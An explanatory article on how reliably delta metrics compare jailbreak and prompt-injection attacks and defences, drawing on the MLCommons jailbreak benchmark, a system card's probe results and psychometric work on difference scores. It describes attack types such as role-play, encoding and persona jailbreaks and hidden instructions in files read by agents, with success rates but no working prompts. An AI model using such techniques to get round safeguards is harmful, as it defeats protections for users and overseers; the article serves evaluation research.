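# How reliable are delta metrics for comparing attacks and defences in AI safety evaluations?

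## What a delta metric measures

A delta metric is a score that compares two rates. In AI safety evaluations, these are usually the rates at which a language model gives harmful responses in a plain condition and after evaluators have added an attack meant to raise the rate or a defence meant to lower it. Developers cite the change when they announce a safeguard, researchers cite it when they announce an attack, and testing bodies use it to compare models. The calculation is usually simple, and most of the difficulty lies in measuring the rates and interpreting the result.

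### Attacks, defences and attack success rate

Developers train language models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help building a weapon. An attack is a technique for getting the harmful response anyway. Much of the research concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise or reframe a forbidden request, for example by wrapping it in a role-play, presenting it as code to complete, or encoding it. In *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, Luo and Han (2026) tested 19 such attacks. Some were fixed templates, some were prompts that a second language model wrote and refined, and some were strings that researchers had optimised using one model's internals and then tried on another. Another kind of attack, prompt injection, targets agents, which are models that read files or web pages and take actions for a user. The attacker hides an instruction in a file or page, and the agent may follow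 it as though the user had given it.

A defence is anything a developer adds to reduce the rate of harmful responses. Luo and Han order defences by when they act: safety training before any request arrives, a filter that blocks suspicious prompts, a rewrite of the prompt, an intervention while the model generates text, a revision of the output, and a filter on the finished response.

An evaluation needs a set of items (test prompts or tasks) and a judge (the person, classifier or language model that decides whether a response counts as harmful). Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of items, or of attempts, on which the judge decides that the attack drew a harmful response. An evaluator who tries each item ten times can report either the share of all attempts that succeeded or the share of items on which at least one attempt succeeded. The second figure is always at least as high as the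 first, so an ASR is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states which one was used.

The baseline is the rate without the attack or defence being tested. For an attack, it is normally the rate when evaluators make the same harmful requests plainly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a jailbreak as a transformation of a prompt, and includes leaving the prompt unchanged as a special case. Under that definition, the baseline is the success rate of an attack that leaves the prompt unchanged, which is why it makes sense to subtract it from another attack's success rate. For a defence, the baseline is usually the rate under attack with the defence switched off, so the same number can be the result of an attack experiment and the baseline of a defence experiment.

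### Four forms of delta

Suppose an attack succeeds on 40% of items against an undefended model (the baseline rate, *b*) and on 10% after the developer adds a filter (the new rate, *a*). Evaluators have four common ways to report the change.

| Form of delta | Formula | From 40% to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | b − a | 30 percentage points |
| Ratio | a / b | 0.25 |
| Relative reduction | (b − a) / b | 75% |
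| Odds ratio | [a / (1 − a)] / [b / (1 − b)] | 0.17, or one sixth |

The odds are the number of harmful responses divided by the number of safe ones, whereas the rate is the number of harmful responses divided by all responses. A rate of 40% means two harmful responses for every three safe ones, or odds of 0.67. A rate of 10% means one for every nine, or odds of 0.11, so the filter divides the odds by six when it lowers the rate from 40% to 10%.

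A developer who announces a 75% reduction and one who announces a drop of 30 points may therefore have tested the same filter. Counting safe responses instead of harmful ones affects each form differently. The safe rate rises from 60% to 90%, so the difference is still 30 points and the odds ratio inverts from one sixth to six. But the ratio is now 1.5 and the relative change is a 50% increase, and a reader can't convert "75% fewer harmful responses" to "50% more safe ones" without knowing the baseline.

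A defence's average percentage reduction also depends on whether the percentages are calculated before or after averaging across attacks. Luo and Han calculate the percentage reduction for each attack and then take the mean. If a defence cuts one attack from 80% to 40% and another from 10% to 1%, the reductions are 50% and 90%, and their mean is 70%. Averaging the rates first gives a fall in ASR from 45% to 20.5%, a reduction of only 54%. The mean of percentages gives a weak attack the same weight as a strong one. That is defensible if the aim is to cover many kinds of attack, but it misleads readers who want to know what share of the harmful responses the defence stopped. Plain differences avoid the problem because the mean of the two drops (40 points and 9 points) equals the drop in the mean, 24.5 points.

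### The MLCommons jailbreak benchmark

MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, has built an evaluation around the plain difference. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Three had 31 billion parameters or fewer and five were larger. The evaluation used 264 seed prompts, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime, privacy and hate. The team implemented twelve attacks but dropped one from the analysis because the judge could not handle it properly.

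The design is paired. Each system first receives the seed prompt as it stands. The evaluators then transform the same seed with a jailbreak and send it to the same system under the same settings, and the same automated judge classifies the responses from both conditions. This holds the harmful objective constant, so that a change in the rate should come from the disguise. The benchmark's delta metric is the Resilience Gap, the safe-response rate at baseline minus the safe-response rate under attack. With *b* and *a* as the unsafe rates, that is

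Resilience Gap = (1 − b) − (1 − a) = a − b,

or ASR minus the baseline unsafe rate. A positive gap means that the attacks made things worse.

Across all systems, hazards and attacks, the unsafe-response rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The same result can be expressed as a ratio of 1.68, a relative increase of 68%, or an odds ratio of 1.84. The baseline rests on less evidence than the design might suggest, because eight systems answered 264 seeds once each, giving 2,112 responses, of which 234 (11.08%) were unsafe.

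Maple and colleagues also grade each system. For most grades, they divide the system's rate of unsafe responses by that of a fixed reference system. A system at half the reference rate or below earns "Very Good", and one at three times the reference rate or above earns "Poor". The gap measures how much the attacks changed a system's behaviour, while the grade compares the system with the reference. A system can have a small gap and a bad grade if it was already unsafe before the attacks.

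Three of the large systems, Gemma 4 31B Instruct, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning they gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests. Maple and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between several explanations: the system may have failed to understand the disguised request, the judge may have failed to decode an obfuscated response, or the system may have refused because it recognised the jailbreak. Luo and Han found a similar pattern in GPT-4o. Plain requests produced harmful responses for 7 of 100 harmful goals, but three attacks that ask the model to adopt an unrestricted persona produced none. Luo and Han attribute this to safety training against well-known personas. A negative delta can therefore result from an ineffective attack and does not prove that a model is robust.

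### A laboratory's table for a defence

Developers publish the corresponding figures for their own safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers prompt injection against coding agents. The security firm Gray Swan supplied an automated attacker, which made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. The evaluators ran it with and without "probes", which are classifiers that inspect what the agent has read before the agent acts on it. The rates here are for the stronger of two versions of the attacker, against models with extended reasoning switched on, and the three deltas are calculated from them.

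| Model | ASR over attempts, without and with probes | Difference (points) | Relative reduction | Odds ratio | Scenarios with at least one success, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.87% → 12.80% | 44.07 | 77% | 0.11 | 38 → 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.87% → 34.09% | 52.78 | 61% | 0.08 | 40 → 39 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.93% → 18.21% | 72.72 | 80% | 0.02 | 40 → 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.47% → 15.76% | 3.71 | 19% | 0.77 | 36 → 35 |

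The probes helped Fable 5 more than Fable 5.1 by the difference and the odds ratio, but less by the relative reduction. All three results are correct, and the choice of measure depends on what the reader wants to know. A larger delta also doesn't mean a safer model. Sonnet 5 gained least from the probes by every measure but still ended with the second-lowest rate, because it started low.

The counting rule changes the delta even more. The probes cut the attack success rate for Fable 5.1 by 44 points when counted over attempts, but only from 95% to 90% when counted over scenarios. They make an attacker with one try much less likely to succeed, but barely reduce the chance of success for an attacker with 200 tries. Anthropic describes the test as a stress test under a very permissive threat model, since Gray Swan had trained the attacker on the same 40 scenarios.

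The "without probes" baseline still included a safeguard. A separate classifier for cybersecurity content ran throughout and redirected about 64% of the requests for Fable 5.1 to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack in the Fable 5.1 evaluation came from a response by that older model. The row labelled Fable 5.1 therefore measures what the probes add to a particular product configuration, which is useful to a customer but of little use to somebody who wants to know about the new model alone.

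### Three questions about a change

People bring three different questions to numbers like these, and evidence that settles one of them may be no help with the others.

*Did the average change?* This is the easiest question to answer, because random errors on single responses largely cancel over a few thousand of them, but it still involves an inference. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a new jailbreak with an ASR of 0.65 and an older rival with 0.40. The new jailbreak succeeded more often in the attempts that were run. The conclusion that it succeeds more often in general is valid only if the two estimands (the exact quantities that the rates are meant to estimate) are of the same kind. They liken a mismatch to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, a flaw that a larger sample would not fix.

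A developer who has to repair a particular weakness needs to know how much one item or one model changed, and an average does not show this. In the MLCommons results, the overall gap was 7.57 points, but the three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points. If all eight systems carry equal weight in the overall figure, the other five must have averaged slightly below zero.

The change in a single item is even harder to measure. Suppose a model gives a harmful response to a certain prompt 30% of the time, with or without the attack. If we run the prompt once in each condition, the two results will differ with probability 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%. Any such difference looks like a change in that item but is due to chance. Over many such items, the apparent gains and losses roughly cancel, so the measured average change is close to zero, which is correct, even though many of the individual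 items appear to have changed.

Some claims compare two changes, such as the claim that one model degrades more than its rival or that one defence works better than another. Both changes must be measured precisely, and the difference between them must be large relative to the error in each. The two measurements must also match in everything except what is being compared. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the drop in the MLCommons benchmark's average gap, from 19.8 points in v0.5 to 7.57 in a later release, as evidence that models had become safer, because the systems, seeds, attacks and judge all differed between the releases.

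### When a shared baseline cancels

Some comparisons between changes are simpler than they look. Let two attacks run on the same model and the same items, with success rates A₁ and A₂, and let B be their common baseline. The difference between the deltas is

(A₁ − B) − (A₂ − B) = A₁ − A₂.

Subtracting one attack's delta from another's on the same model cancels the shared baseline and any error in it. Luo and Han set a separate query budget for each family of attacks and counted a harmful goal as broken if any query succeeded. Attacks that use a second language model to write the prompts had 80 queries per goal. Against GPT-4o, two of these attacks, ReNeLLM and PAP, broke 87% and 41% of the goals, while plain requests with the same allowance broke 11%. The deltas are 76 and 30 points. They differ by 46 points, as the raw rates do, and would still differ by 46 if the true baseline were 5% or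 20%. Ranking attacks on one model therefore doesn't require a baseline. Dividing one attack's ratio or odds ratio by the other's also cancels the baseline. When two defences share an undefended rate, that rate remains in the relative reduction as a divisor, but it doesn't affect which defence ranks higher.

Baseline error cancels only when both deltas use the same baseline measurement. If two research groups each measured their own baseline for the same model, each delta contains a separate baseline error, and subtracting one delta from the other removes neither.

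With two models nothing cancels. Each has its own baseline, and

(A₁ − B₁) − (A₂ − B₂) = (A₁ − A₂) − (B₁ − B₂).

ReNeLLM broke 91% of the goals on Vicuna, an older open model, and 87% on GPT-4o. But plain requests, with 80 tries each, already broke 98% on Vicuna. Vicuna's delta is therefore −7 points, against 76 for GPT-4o, so Vicuna looks more resilient by 83 points even though the attack broke more goals on it. Those 83 points are the 87-point difference between the baselines minus the 4-point difference between the attack rates. A ranking of models by Resilience Gap depends on both measured rates for each model, and an error in either one affects the ranking directly.

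### Observed scores, true scores and reliability

Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities and traits with tests, has a simple model for this kind of error. Any observed score X is the sum of a true score T and an error E:

X = T + E.

The true score, T, is the average that endless repetitions of the same measurement would give. The error is the difference between a particular measurement and that average, and over endless repetitions it averages to zero. A true score can still be wrong, because if a judge makes the same mistake on every repetition, the mistake becomes part of T and repeating the test will never expose it. For example, the MLCommons judge flagged 37.9% of safe responses as unsafe when checked against human labels. Chouldechova and colleagues make the same distinction between reliability, which concerns sampling variation, and validity, which concerns systematic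 mismeasurement, and they regard validity as the larger problem for ASR comparisons.

Reliability is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from true differences between the things measured. If the errors are unrelated to the true scores,

reliability = Var(T) / Var(X) = Var(T) / [Var(T) + Var(E)].

A value of 1 means that all the observed differences are real, and 0 means that they are all noise. The formula requires a choice that is easy to miss, which is the set of units over which to compute the variance. In a safety evaluation the units may be models or items, and the same responses can be reliable for comparing one and nearly useless for comparing the other.

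Suppose evaluators run 264 prompts once each, and the model's true rate of harmful responses is 10% for half of the prompts and 30% for the other half. With prompts as the units, each true rate is 0.1 from the mean of 0.2, so Var(T) is 0.01. Each observed score is 0 or 1, so the variance of the observed scores is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Reliability is therefore 0.01 / 0.16, or about 0.06, which means that anyone using this run to identify the more dangerous prompts would be selecting them mostly by chance.

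If the units are models instead, with the same prompts, number of runs and judge, each model's score is an average over all 264 prompts. The error variance of a single response was 0.16 − 0.01 = 0.15, and averaging divides it by 264, leaving about 0.0006. If the models' true rates also have a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 10 points), reliability is 0.01 / 0.0106, or roughly 0.95.

Both figures depend on how the test is used. Running each prompt 200 times would raise the reliability for prompts from 0.06 to 0.93, provided the runs were independent. If the models' true rates had a standard deviation of 1 point instead of 10, the reliability for models would fall from 0.95 to about 0.15, even with the same measurement error. A benchmark that reliably separates weak models from strong ones may therefore be unable to rank the strong ones.

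Maple and colleagues use an extension of this model, generalizability theory, which divides the error among its sources. They treat version 1.0 as a design study, a first run meant to estimate how much variance comes from the attacks, the seeds, the systems, the judge and the human annotators, so that the next release can sample more heavily where the variance is greatest. They identify the baseline, with its 24 seeds per hazard, as the smallest sample in the process, and it enters every Resilience Gap they report. When the score is itself a change, T is the true change, and the score's reliability depends on how much the true change varies across models or items. That variation can be very small even when both underlying rates are reliable.

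## Why a difference can be less reliable than the two scores behind it

Models that answer many harmful requests under one condition tend to answer many under another, so two rates measured on the same models usually have a lot in common. Subtracting one rate from the other removes the common part but leaves the measurement error from both, so error can make up a much larger share of the difference than of either rate. Psychologists ran into this problem when they subtracted pupils' first test scores from their second to see who had learned most. They have argued about it since the 1950s, and most of the arguments also apply to attacks and defences.

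### The classical formula

Let X be a model's observed rate in one condition, Y its observed rate in the other, and D = Y − X the difference. The reliability of D, like that of any score, is the share of its variance that comes from true differences:

R_D = Var(T_Y − T_X) / Var(Y − X).

The variance of a difference is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how far the two quantities rise and fall together. Let s_X and s_Y be the standard deviations of the observed rates across models, R_X and R_Y their reliabilities, and r the correlation between them. By the definition of reliability, the true variance of X is R_X s_X². If the errors in X and Y are unrelated, they add nothing to the covariance, so the true scores have the same covariance as the observed ones, r s_X s_Y. Substituting gives

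R_D = (R_X s_X² + R_Y s_Y² − 2 r s_X s_Y) / (s_X² + s_Y² − 2 r s_X s_Y).

When the two standard deviations are equal, they cancel, leaving

R_D = (R̄ − r) / (1 − r),

where R̄ is the mean of the two reliabilities. Two scores with reliabilities of 0.9 and a correlation of 0.8 yield a difference with a reliability of (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

If each observed score has a variance of 1, its true variance is 0.9 and its error variance is 0.1. The difference has a true variance of only 0.9 + 0.9 − 2 × 0.8 = 0.2, because subtraction removes most of what the scores share. Its error variance is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so half of the variance in the difference is noise, compared with 10% for each score.

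### Two attacks and 100 prompts

Suppose evaluators test many models with two attacks and want to know which models are especially vulnerable to the second. The models' true ASRs have a standard deviation of 10 points under each attack and correlate at 0.8 across the two attacks. Each measured rate comes from 100 prompts, drawn afresh for every model and attack. If the rates are near 50%, a single response has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so a rate over 100 responses has an error variance of 0.0025 (25 squared percentage points) and a standard error of 5 points.

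| Score | True variance | Error variance | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR under either attack | 100 | 25 | 0.80 |
| Difference between the two ASRs | 40 | 50 | 0.44 |

The true covariance is 0.8 × 10 × 10 = 80, so the true variance of the difference is 100 + 100 − 2 × 80 = 40. The short formula gives the same reliability if we use the correlation between the observed rates, which error has reduced to 80 / 125 = 0.64. The reliability of the difference is then (0.80 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) = 0.44.

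If true scores and errors both follow normal distributions, evaluators who compare two randomly chosen models by their ASR under one attack, which has a reliability of 0.80, will put them in the wrong order about 15% of the time. If they compare the models by the difference in ASR between two attacks, which has a reliability of 0.44, they will be wrong about 27% of the time. With 400 prompts per rate instead of 100, the reliability of each rate rises to 0.94 and that of the difference to 0.76.

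### When both conditions use the same prompts

Most evaluations, including the MLCommons benchmark, use the same prompts in both conditions, so the errors in the two rates are correlated. If a sample happens to contain many prompts on which a model is weak, both of its rates rise, and the subtraction removes part of that error. Suppose half of the error variance in the example comes from which prompts were drawn, and the draw shifts both rates equally. The other half comes from chance in single responses, which is unaffected by sharing prompts. The errors then correlate at 0.5, the error variance of the difference falls from 50 to 25, and its reliability rises from 0.44 to 40 / 65 = 0.62.

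Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, call two scores "linked" when they come from the same conditions of observation, and give separate formulas for linked and independent scores. The textbook formula is wrong for linked scores. In the example, sharing prompts raises the observed correlation from 0.64 to 0.74. An evaluator who put 0.74 into the textbook formula would get a reliability of 0.23, when the true figure is 0.62. The formula treats all of the correlation as true variance lost in subtraction, but some of it is shared error, and removing that error makes the difference more reliable.

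The remedy is to take the covariance in the numerator from independent observations, for instance between the rates under the first attack on half of the prompts and the rates under the second attack on the other half. The denominator keeps the linked covariance. Multivariate generalizability theory provides a direct estimate of the shared error, and Karatoprak Ersen, Lee and Yarbrough (2025) apply it to school tests in *Reliability of Difference Scores Obtained from Nested Data*. *Estimating difference-score reliability in pretest-posttest settings*, a 2021 simulation study, found that calculating reliability from the separate items was less biased and more precise than the traditional method.

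Linked errors can also correlate negatively. Cronbach and Furby give the example of reading speed and comprehension measured on the same passages, where a rise in one score is likely to lower the other. The same would happen if an attack worked best on the prompts that a model refuses most firmly without it, and sharing prompts would then make the difference less reliable.

### The case against change scores

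Cronbach and Furby conclude that gain scores seldom help researchers, whatever corrections they apply. They object partly because a raw gain contains the error of the first measurement with its sign reversed, so people who were unlucky on the first test appear to have learned more. The next section discusses this problem as regression to the mean. More broadly, they argue that most questions that seem to need a change score can be answered better without one. They examine four purposes for which researchers had used such scores, and each has a counterpart in safety evaluation.

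When researchers run a randomised experiment to find out whether a treatment works, Cronbach and Furby recommend comparing the groups' final scores, with a statistical adjustment for their initial scores. With a single group, the average gain is the difference between the initial and final means, and calculating a gain for each person adds nothing. An evaluator who only wants to know whether an attack raises the average rate is asking the same kind of question.

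Other researchers want to know what kind of person gains most. To answer this, Cronbach and Furby would predict the final score from the initial score and other characteristics. An evaluator who wants to know whether small models hold up worse under attack than large ones could likewise predict the rate under attack from the baseline rate and model size, without ranking models by the difference between the two rates.

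They do recommend a kind of gain score for one use, selecting individuals, such as pupils who need special help. Even then, they replace the raw gain with a residual gain, which is the difference between a person's final score and the score predicted from their starting measures.

The remaining use is to define a trait by subtraction, as when psychologists define self-satisfaction as the difference between how people rate themselves and how they rate their ideal self. Cronbach and Furby see little reason to prefer Y − X to the more general Y − aX, with the weight *a* chosen so that the result best predicts what the trait ought to predict. The Resilience Gap also defines a trait by subtraction, with *a* fixed at 1. If a company wants to know how many harmful responses its users will extract from a model, the best weight for the baseline may well be 0, which means using only the rate under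 attack.

They also warn that the same test can measure different things on two occasions. In studies of motor skills by the psychologist Edwin Fleishman, performance on the first few trials correlated with cognitive ability, and later performance correlated more with motor ability. Two scores on a common scale can still be subtracted in such cases, but the difference may not describe change in any single attribute. Comparing plain requests with encoded ones raises the same difficulty, because both test whether the model refuses but the encoded ones also test whether it can decode them. Maple and colleagues note that a model below some level of capability can't decode the request and responds harmlessly for reasons unrelated to safety.

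### The defence of change scores

Later authors accepted the algebra but disputed the numbers people had put into it. In 1983, Rogosa and Willett used an algebraic argument and a worked example to challenge the claim that difference scores are always unreliable. Willett's notes in the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change* call this claim the "standard myth". Differences are unreliable when everyone changes by about the same amount, but reliability rises when people truly change by different amounts, because there is more true variance in the differences.

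In the two-attack example, the true ASRs could correlate at 0.2 instead of 0.8 while the prompts, the error and the reliability of each rate stayed the same. The true variance of the difference would then be 160 instead of 40, and the reliability of the difference would be 160 / 210 = 0.76, almost as high as the 0.80 of the rates.

Some evidence suggests that models respond differently to different attacks. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) compared attacks on AI agents through two channels, the data that an agent reads and the schemas that define its tools. In 35 of 78 pairs of models, the model with the higher attack success rate in one channel had the lower rate in the other. If the rates were normally distributed, that many reversals would correspond to a correlation of about 0.16 between the channels. If the rates in each channel also had a reliability of 0.8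 and their errors were unrelated, the difference between channels would have a reliability of 0.76. But noise also reverses pairs and lowers correlations, so a count of reversals doesn't establish how much of the disagreement is real.

Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, attack two assumptions behind the pessimistic tables in textbooks. Those tables vary the reliability of the scores while holding their observed correlation fixed. But more reliable scores also correlate more strongly, because there is less error to dilute the correlation. Williams and Zimmerman hold the correlation between true scores fixed instead. With equal reliabilities R, equal standard deviations and a true correlation of r_T, the formula becomes

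R_D = R(1 − r_T) / (1 − R r_T).

Test designers need to know how much a difference improves when the scores behind it improve. If the true correlation between the scores is 0.20, raising their reliability from 0.30 to 0.75 raises the reliability of the difference from 0.25 to 0.70.

The textbook tables also assume that the scores are equally spread out before and after the treatment. When the two reliabilities are equal, this assumption gives the lowest possible reliability for the difference. Treatments often change the spread, and so do attacks. In the MLCommons results, the standard deviation of unsafe rates across the eleven hazards is about 6.3 points at baseline and about 2.5 points under attack.

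Models could plausibly show the opposite pattern, with baseline rates bunched near zero and rates under attack widely spread. Suppose the true baseline rates average 5% with a standard deviation of 2 points, the true rates under attack average 50% with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the two correlate at 0.5. With 100 independent prompts per rate, the error variances are about 5 and 25 squared points. Reliability is then only 0.46 for the baseline rate, but 0.90 for the rate under attack and 0.87 for the difference.

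That reliability is respectable, but almost none of it comes from the subtraction. The true gap in this example correlates at 0.99 with the true rate under attack, so it ranks the models almost exactly as that rate alone would. A difference can be highly reliable because models change by different amounts or because one of the two scores hardly varies. Evaluators should check the spread of both rates before they treat the gap as a separate property of a model.

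### Detecting a change on average

*Unreliability of difference scores* (Overall and Woodward, 1975) showed that low reliability need not harm a test of whether a treatment works. Under some conditions, such a test is most likely to detect a real effect when the difference scores have a reliability of zero.

Suppose evaluators try an attack on ten models, and it raises the true ASR by 10 points on average. As in the example with independent prompts, each measured change has an error variance of 50 squared points. The table shows the effect of increasing the variation in the true changes. For ten models, the ratio in the last column must exceed about 2.26 for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level.

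| Standard deviation of the true changes | Reliability of the changes | Standard error of the mean change | Mean change divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 | 2.2 | 4.5 |
| 6.3 points | 0.44 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 14.1 points | 0.80 | 5.0 | 2.0 |

In the first row, the attack raises every model's rate by exactly 10 points. All the variation in the measured changes is therefore error and their reliability is zero, yet this row gives the strongest evidence that the attack works. In the last row, the changes are reliable enough to rank the models, but ten models are too few to show that the average change differs from zero. Overall and Woodward (1976) pointed out in *Reassertion of the paradoxical power of tests of significance* that zero reliability is only the extreme case of a continuous relationship between reliability and the strength of the evidence.

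This calculation tests whether the attack would work on average across a larger population of models, treating these ten as a sample from it. If the evaluators care only about these ten models, real variation among them adds no uncertainty to their average, and the standard error is 2.2 points in every row. Benchmark developers rarely state which of these claims they are making.

The result looks paradoxical because people use "reliability" to mean precision, but the formula defines it as a ratio. *Resolving the Issue of How Reliability is Related to Statistical Power* (Zimmerman and Zumbo, 2015) explains that reliability depends on the ratio of true variance to error variance, while power depends on their sum. Its simulated significance tests raised a measure's reliability from 0.50 to 0.80 in two ways. Power increased when the error variance was reduced, but fell when the true variance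 was increased to reach the same reliability.

*Reliability and statistical power* (Krajcsi, 2026) separates absolute reliability, the amount of measurement error, from relative reliability, which compares that error with the differences among the people measured. *Commentary on the Commentaries of Collins and Humphreys* (Williams and Zimmerman, 1996) gives an extreme example in which six people all have a true score of 100 and the test measures each to within a ten-billionth of a point. The test's relative reliability is zero because the tiny errors are the only differences among their scores.

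Humphreys and Drasgow (1989), in *Some comments on the relation between reliability and statistical power*, dispute the conclusion that reliability is unimportant here, because the statistical model behind it rarely suits psychological data. Overall (1989), in *Contradictions Can Never a Paradox Resolve*, replies that zero reliability was an extreme example chosen to counter a spreading belief that researchers should avoid difference scores. He agrees that the original measurements should be reliable. Noisy measurements correlate weakly, and subtracting a weakly correlated baseline can add more noise than it removes. When both scores have the same variance, the difference varies less than the final score only if the two correlate above 0.5.

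Overall also defends using differences to compare groups that started from different levels, as models usually do. In simulations he ran with a colleague, plain differences kept false positives under control in such comparisons. Percentage changes produced too many, as did the adjustment for initial scores that Cronbach and Furby recommend for randomised experiments. This is a point in favour of the Resilience Gap over a percentage reduction, but it depends on defining "no effect" as leaving the distance between the groups unchanged in points. That definition is doubtful when one group starts close to zero.

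### The reliability paradox

*The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) tested how well some of the best-established effects in psychology distinguish one person from another. One is the Stroop effect, in which people take longer to identify the colour of a word's letters when the word names a different colour. A large replication project had reproduced it in every laboratory that tried. Hedge and colleagues gave students seven tasks that measure such effects, in three studies with 50, 62 and 42 participants. Each participant did the tasks in two sessions about three weeks apart. Most of the tasks yield a difference score, which is the difference in performance between a hard condition and an easy one. The researchers measured the consistency of each score across sessions with an intraclass correlation, the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between people.

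| Score | Easier condition | Harder condition | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanker task, response time, study 1 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.40 |
| Flanker task, response time, study 2 | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Stroop task, response time, study 1 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Number and hand task, response time, study 3 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Navon task, local letters, response time, study 3 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.14 |
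| Navon task, local letters, errors, study 3 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.82 |

In the flanker task, participants report the direction of an arrow while other symbols above and below it agree or conflict with it. Each participant completed 240 trials per condition in each session, so a very short test does not explain the low reliability of 0.40, though that estimate is uncertain (95% interval 0.12 to 0.61). The same students filled in a questionnaire designed to measure stable differences in impulsivity. Its scales had reliabilities between 0.70 and 0.91, so the students were not simply too similar or too erratic to measure.

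Subtracting the flanker times reduced measurement error, but it reduced the variation between people even more, so the difference was worse than either score at telling people apart. The typical error was 24 milliseconds in the easy condition, 32 in the hard one and 15 in the difference. Leaving aside overall shifts between sessions, the published figures imply that people's true times in the easy condition had a standard deviation of about 40 milliseconds, while their true differences between conditions had one of only about 12.

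The exception in the last row of the table fits this explanation. In the Navon task, participants see large letters made up of small ones and, for this score, must name the small ones. They made few errors in the easy condition, so the baseline varied little and the difference mostly reflected the hard condition. The gap was reliable for the same reason when the models' baselines clustered near zero.

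Hedge and colleagues argue that experimenters select for this problem. Effects that are about the same size in everyone are easy to reproduce, so the tasks that produce them become standard, even though they are poor measures of how individuals differ. Safety benchmarks may do something similar. The MLCommons team tried different configurations of each attack on three development models and kept the ones with the highest success rates across them. That procedure finds attacks that work broadly, without checking whether their effects differ from one model to another.

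Test designers can improve reliability by changing the tasks. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* describes five experiments with tasks modified to make people process the conflicting information more fully. A modified flanker task and a task combining the Stroop task with another each gave reliable estimates of individual differences in fewer than 100 trials. Designers of a safety benchmark could similarly choose attacks and prompts for how well they distinguish among models, as well as for how often they succeed. They would need to choose the attacks using one set of models and make the final comparison on another.

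### An attack that works on every model but ranks them badly

Both findings can apply to the same experiment. Suppose an attack raises the true ASR of ten models by 20 points on average, with a standard deviation of 3 points across models. With 100 independent prompts per condition, each measured gap again has an error variance of about 50. All ten measured gaps will be positive about 95% of the time, and the mean gap will be about eight times its standard error, which is strong evidence that the attack works. But the gaps have a reliability of only 9 / 59 = 0.15, and ranking the models by these gaps will put about 37% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for a random ranking.

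In an early release of its benchmark, MLCommons reported that none of the 39 models it tested scored as well under attack as at baseline. This is strong evidence that the attacks worked in general, but a buyer can learn very little from it about whether the model with the fifth-smallest gap between the two scores is more resilient than the one with the tenth-smallest.

In the v1.0 results, the reliability of the gaps depends heavily on which models are compared. The three smaller systems had a mean gap of about 21 points, while the five larger ones averaged close to zero. That difference alone gives the gaps a variance of roughly 108 squared points across the panel. If each condition had only 264 responses with independent errors, a gap would have a sampling variance of about 9 squared points at the benchmark's average rates, so the reliability across all eight systems would be above 0.9.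 Among the five larger systems, however, true gaps with a standard deviation of 3 points would give a reliability of only about 0.5. The benchmark could therefore separate the two size classes but still be unable to rank the larger systems, which are probably the ones most buyers are choosing between.

These estimates ignore the automated judge, whose mistakes may affect some systems more than others. Such mistakes can make a ranking repeatable and wrong.

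The reliability of a difference also depends on what is being ranked. In Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues' data, 1,517 students had 89 teachers in 32 school districts, and differences on the same test were more reliable for ranking students than districts. Leaving students or teachers out of the calculation for districts overstated the reliability. Ranking hazards by their average gap, without allowing for the 24 particular seeds that represent each hazard, would be the same mistake.

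For one system and one hazard, the MLCommons baseline consists of 24 responses. If the true rate is 11%, the baseline's standard error is about 6.4 points, nearly as large as the benchmark's overall gap of 7.57 points. Maple and colleagues withhold these detailed results because they can't yet give adequate margins of error for them. They do publish each system's overall gap, but without a margin of error. GPT-OSS 120B has a gap of 3.3 points, and if its baseline is near the 11% average, that baseline alone has a standard error of about 1.9 points. Using the same seeds under attack should cancel some of this error, but the published figures don't show how much.

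## Regression to the mean when prompts and attacks are chosen by their results

Measurement error distorts results more when evaluators use a noisy result to decide which prompts or attacks to keep. An attack that succeeded once on a prompt may usually succeed on it, or it may have been lucky. A set of prompts chosen this way includes both cases. When someone runs the set again, many of the lucky successes don't repeat, so the success rate falls even though neither the model nor the attack has changed.

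This is regression to the mean, the tendency of cases chosen for an extreme first score to score closer to the average when measured again. Francis Galton described it in the nineteenth century, after finding that the children of tall or short parents tend to be closer to average height than their parents. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* warns that people easily mistake it for the effect of a programme when there is no comparison group.

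Medical trials are prone to regression to the mean because patients tend to seek help when their symptoms are at their worst, so many would have improved anyway. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* notes that a trial can also cause the problem by admitting only patients whose score exceeds a threshold. An evaluator who keeps only the prompts that broke a model applies a similar entry rule.

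### The expected second score

Suppose evaluators measure the same set of cases twice under the same conditions. Let μ be the mean score and r the correlation between the two measurements. If the relationship is linear, a case that first scored x has an expected second score of

E(second | first = x) = μ + r(x − μ).

On average, a case's result in the second run is r times as far from the mean as its result in the first. If the errors in the two runs are unrelated and equally large, r is the reliability of a single run.

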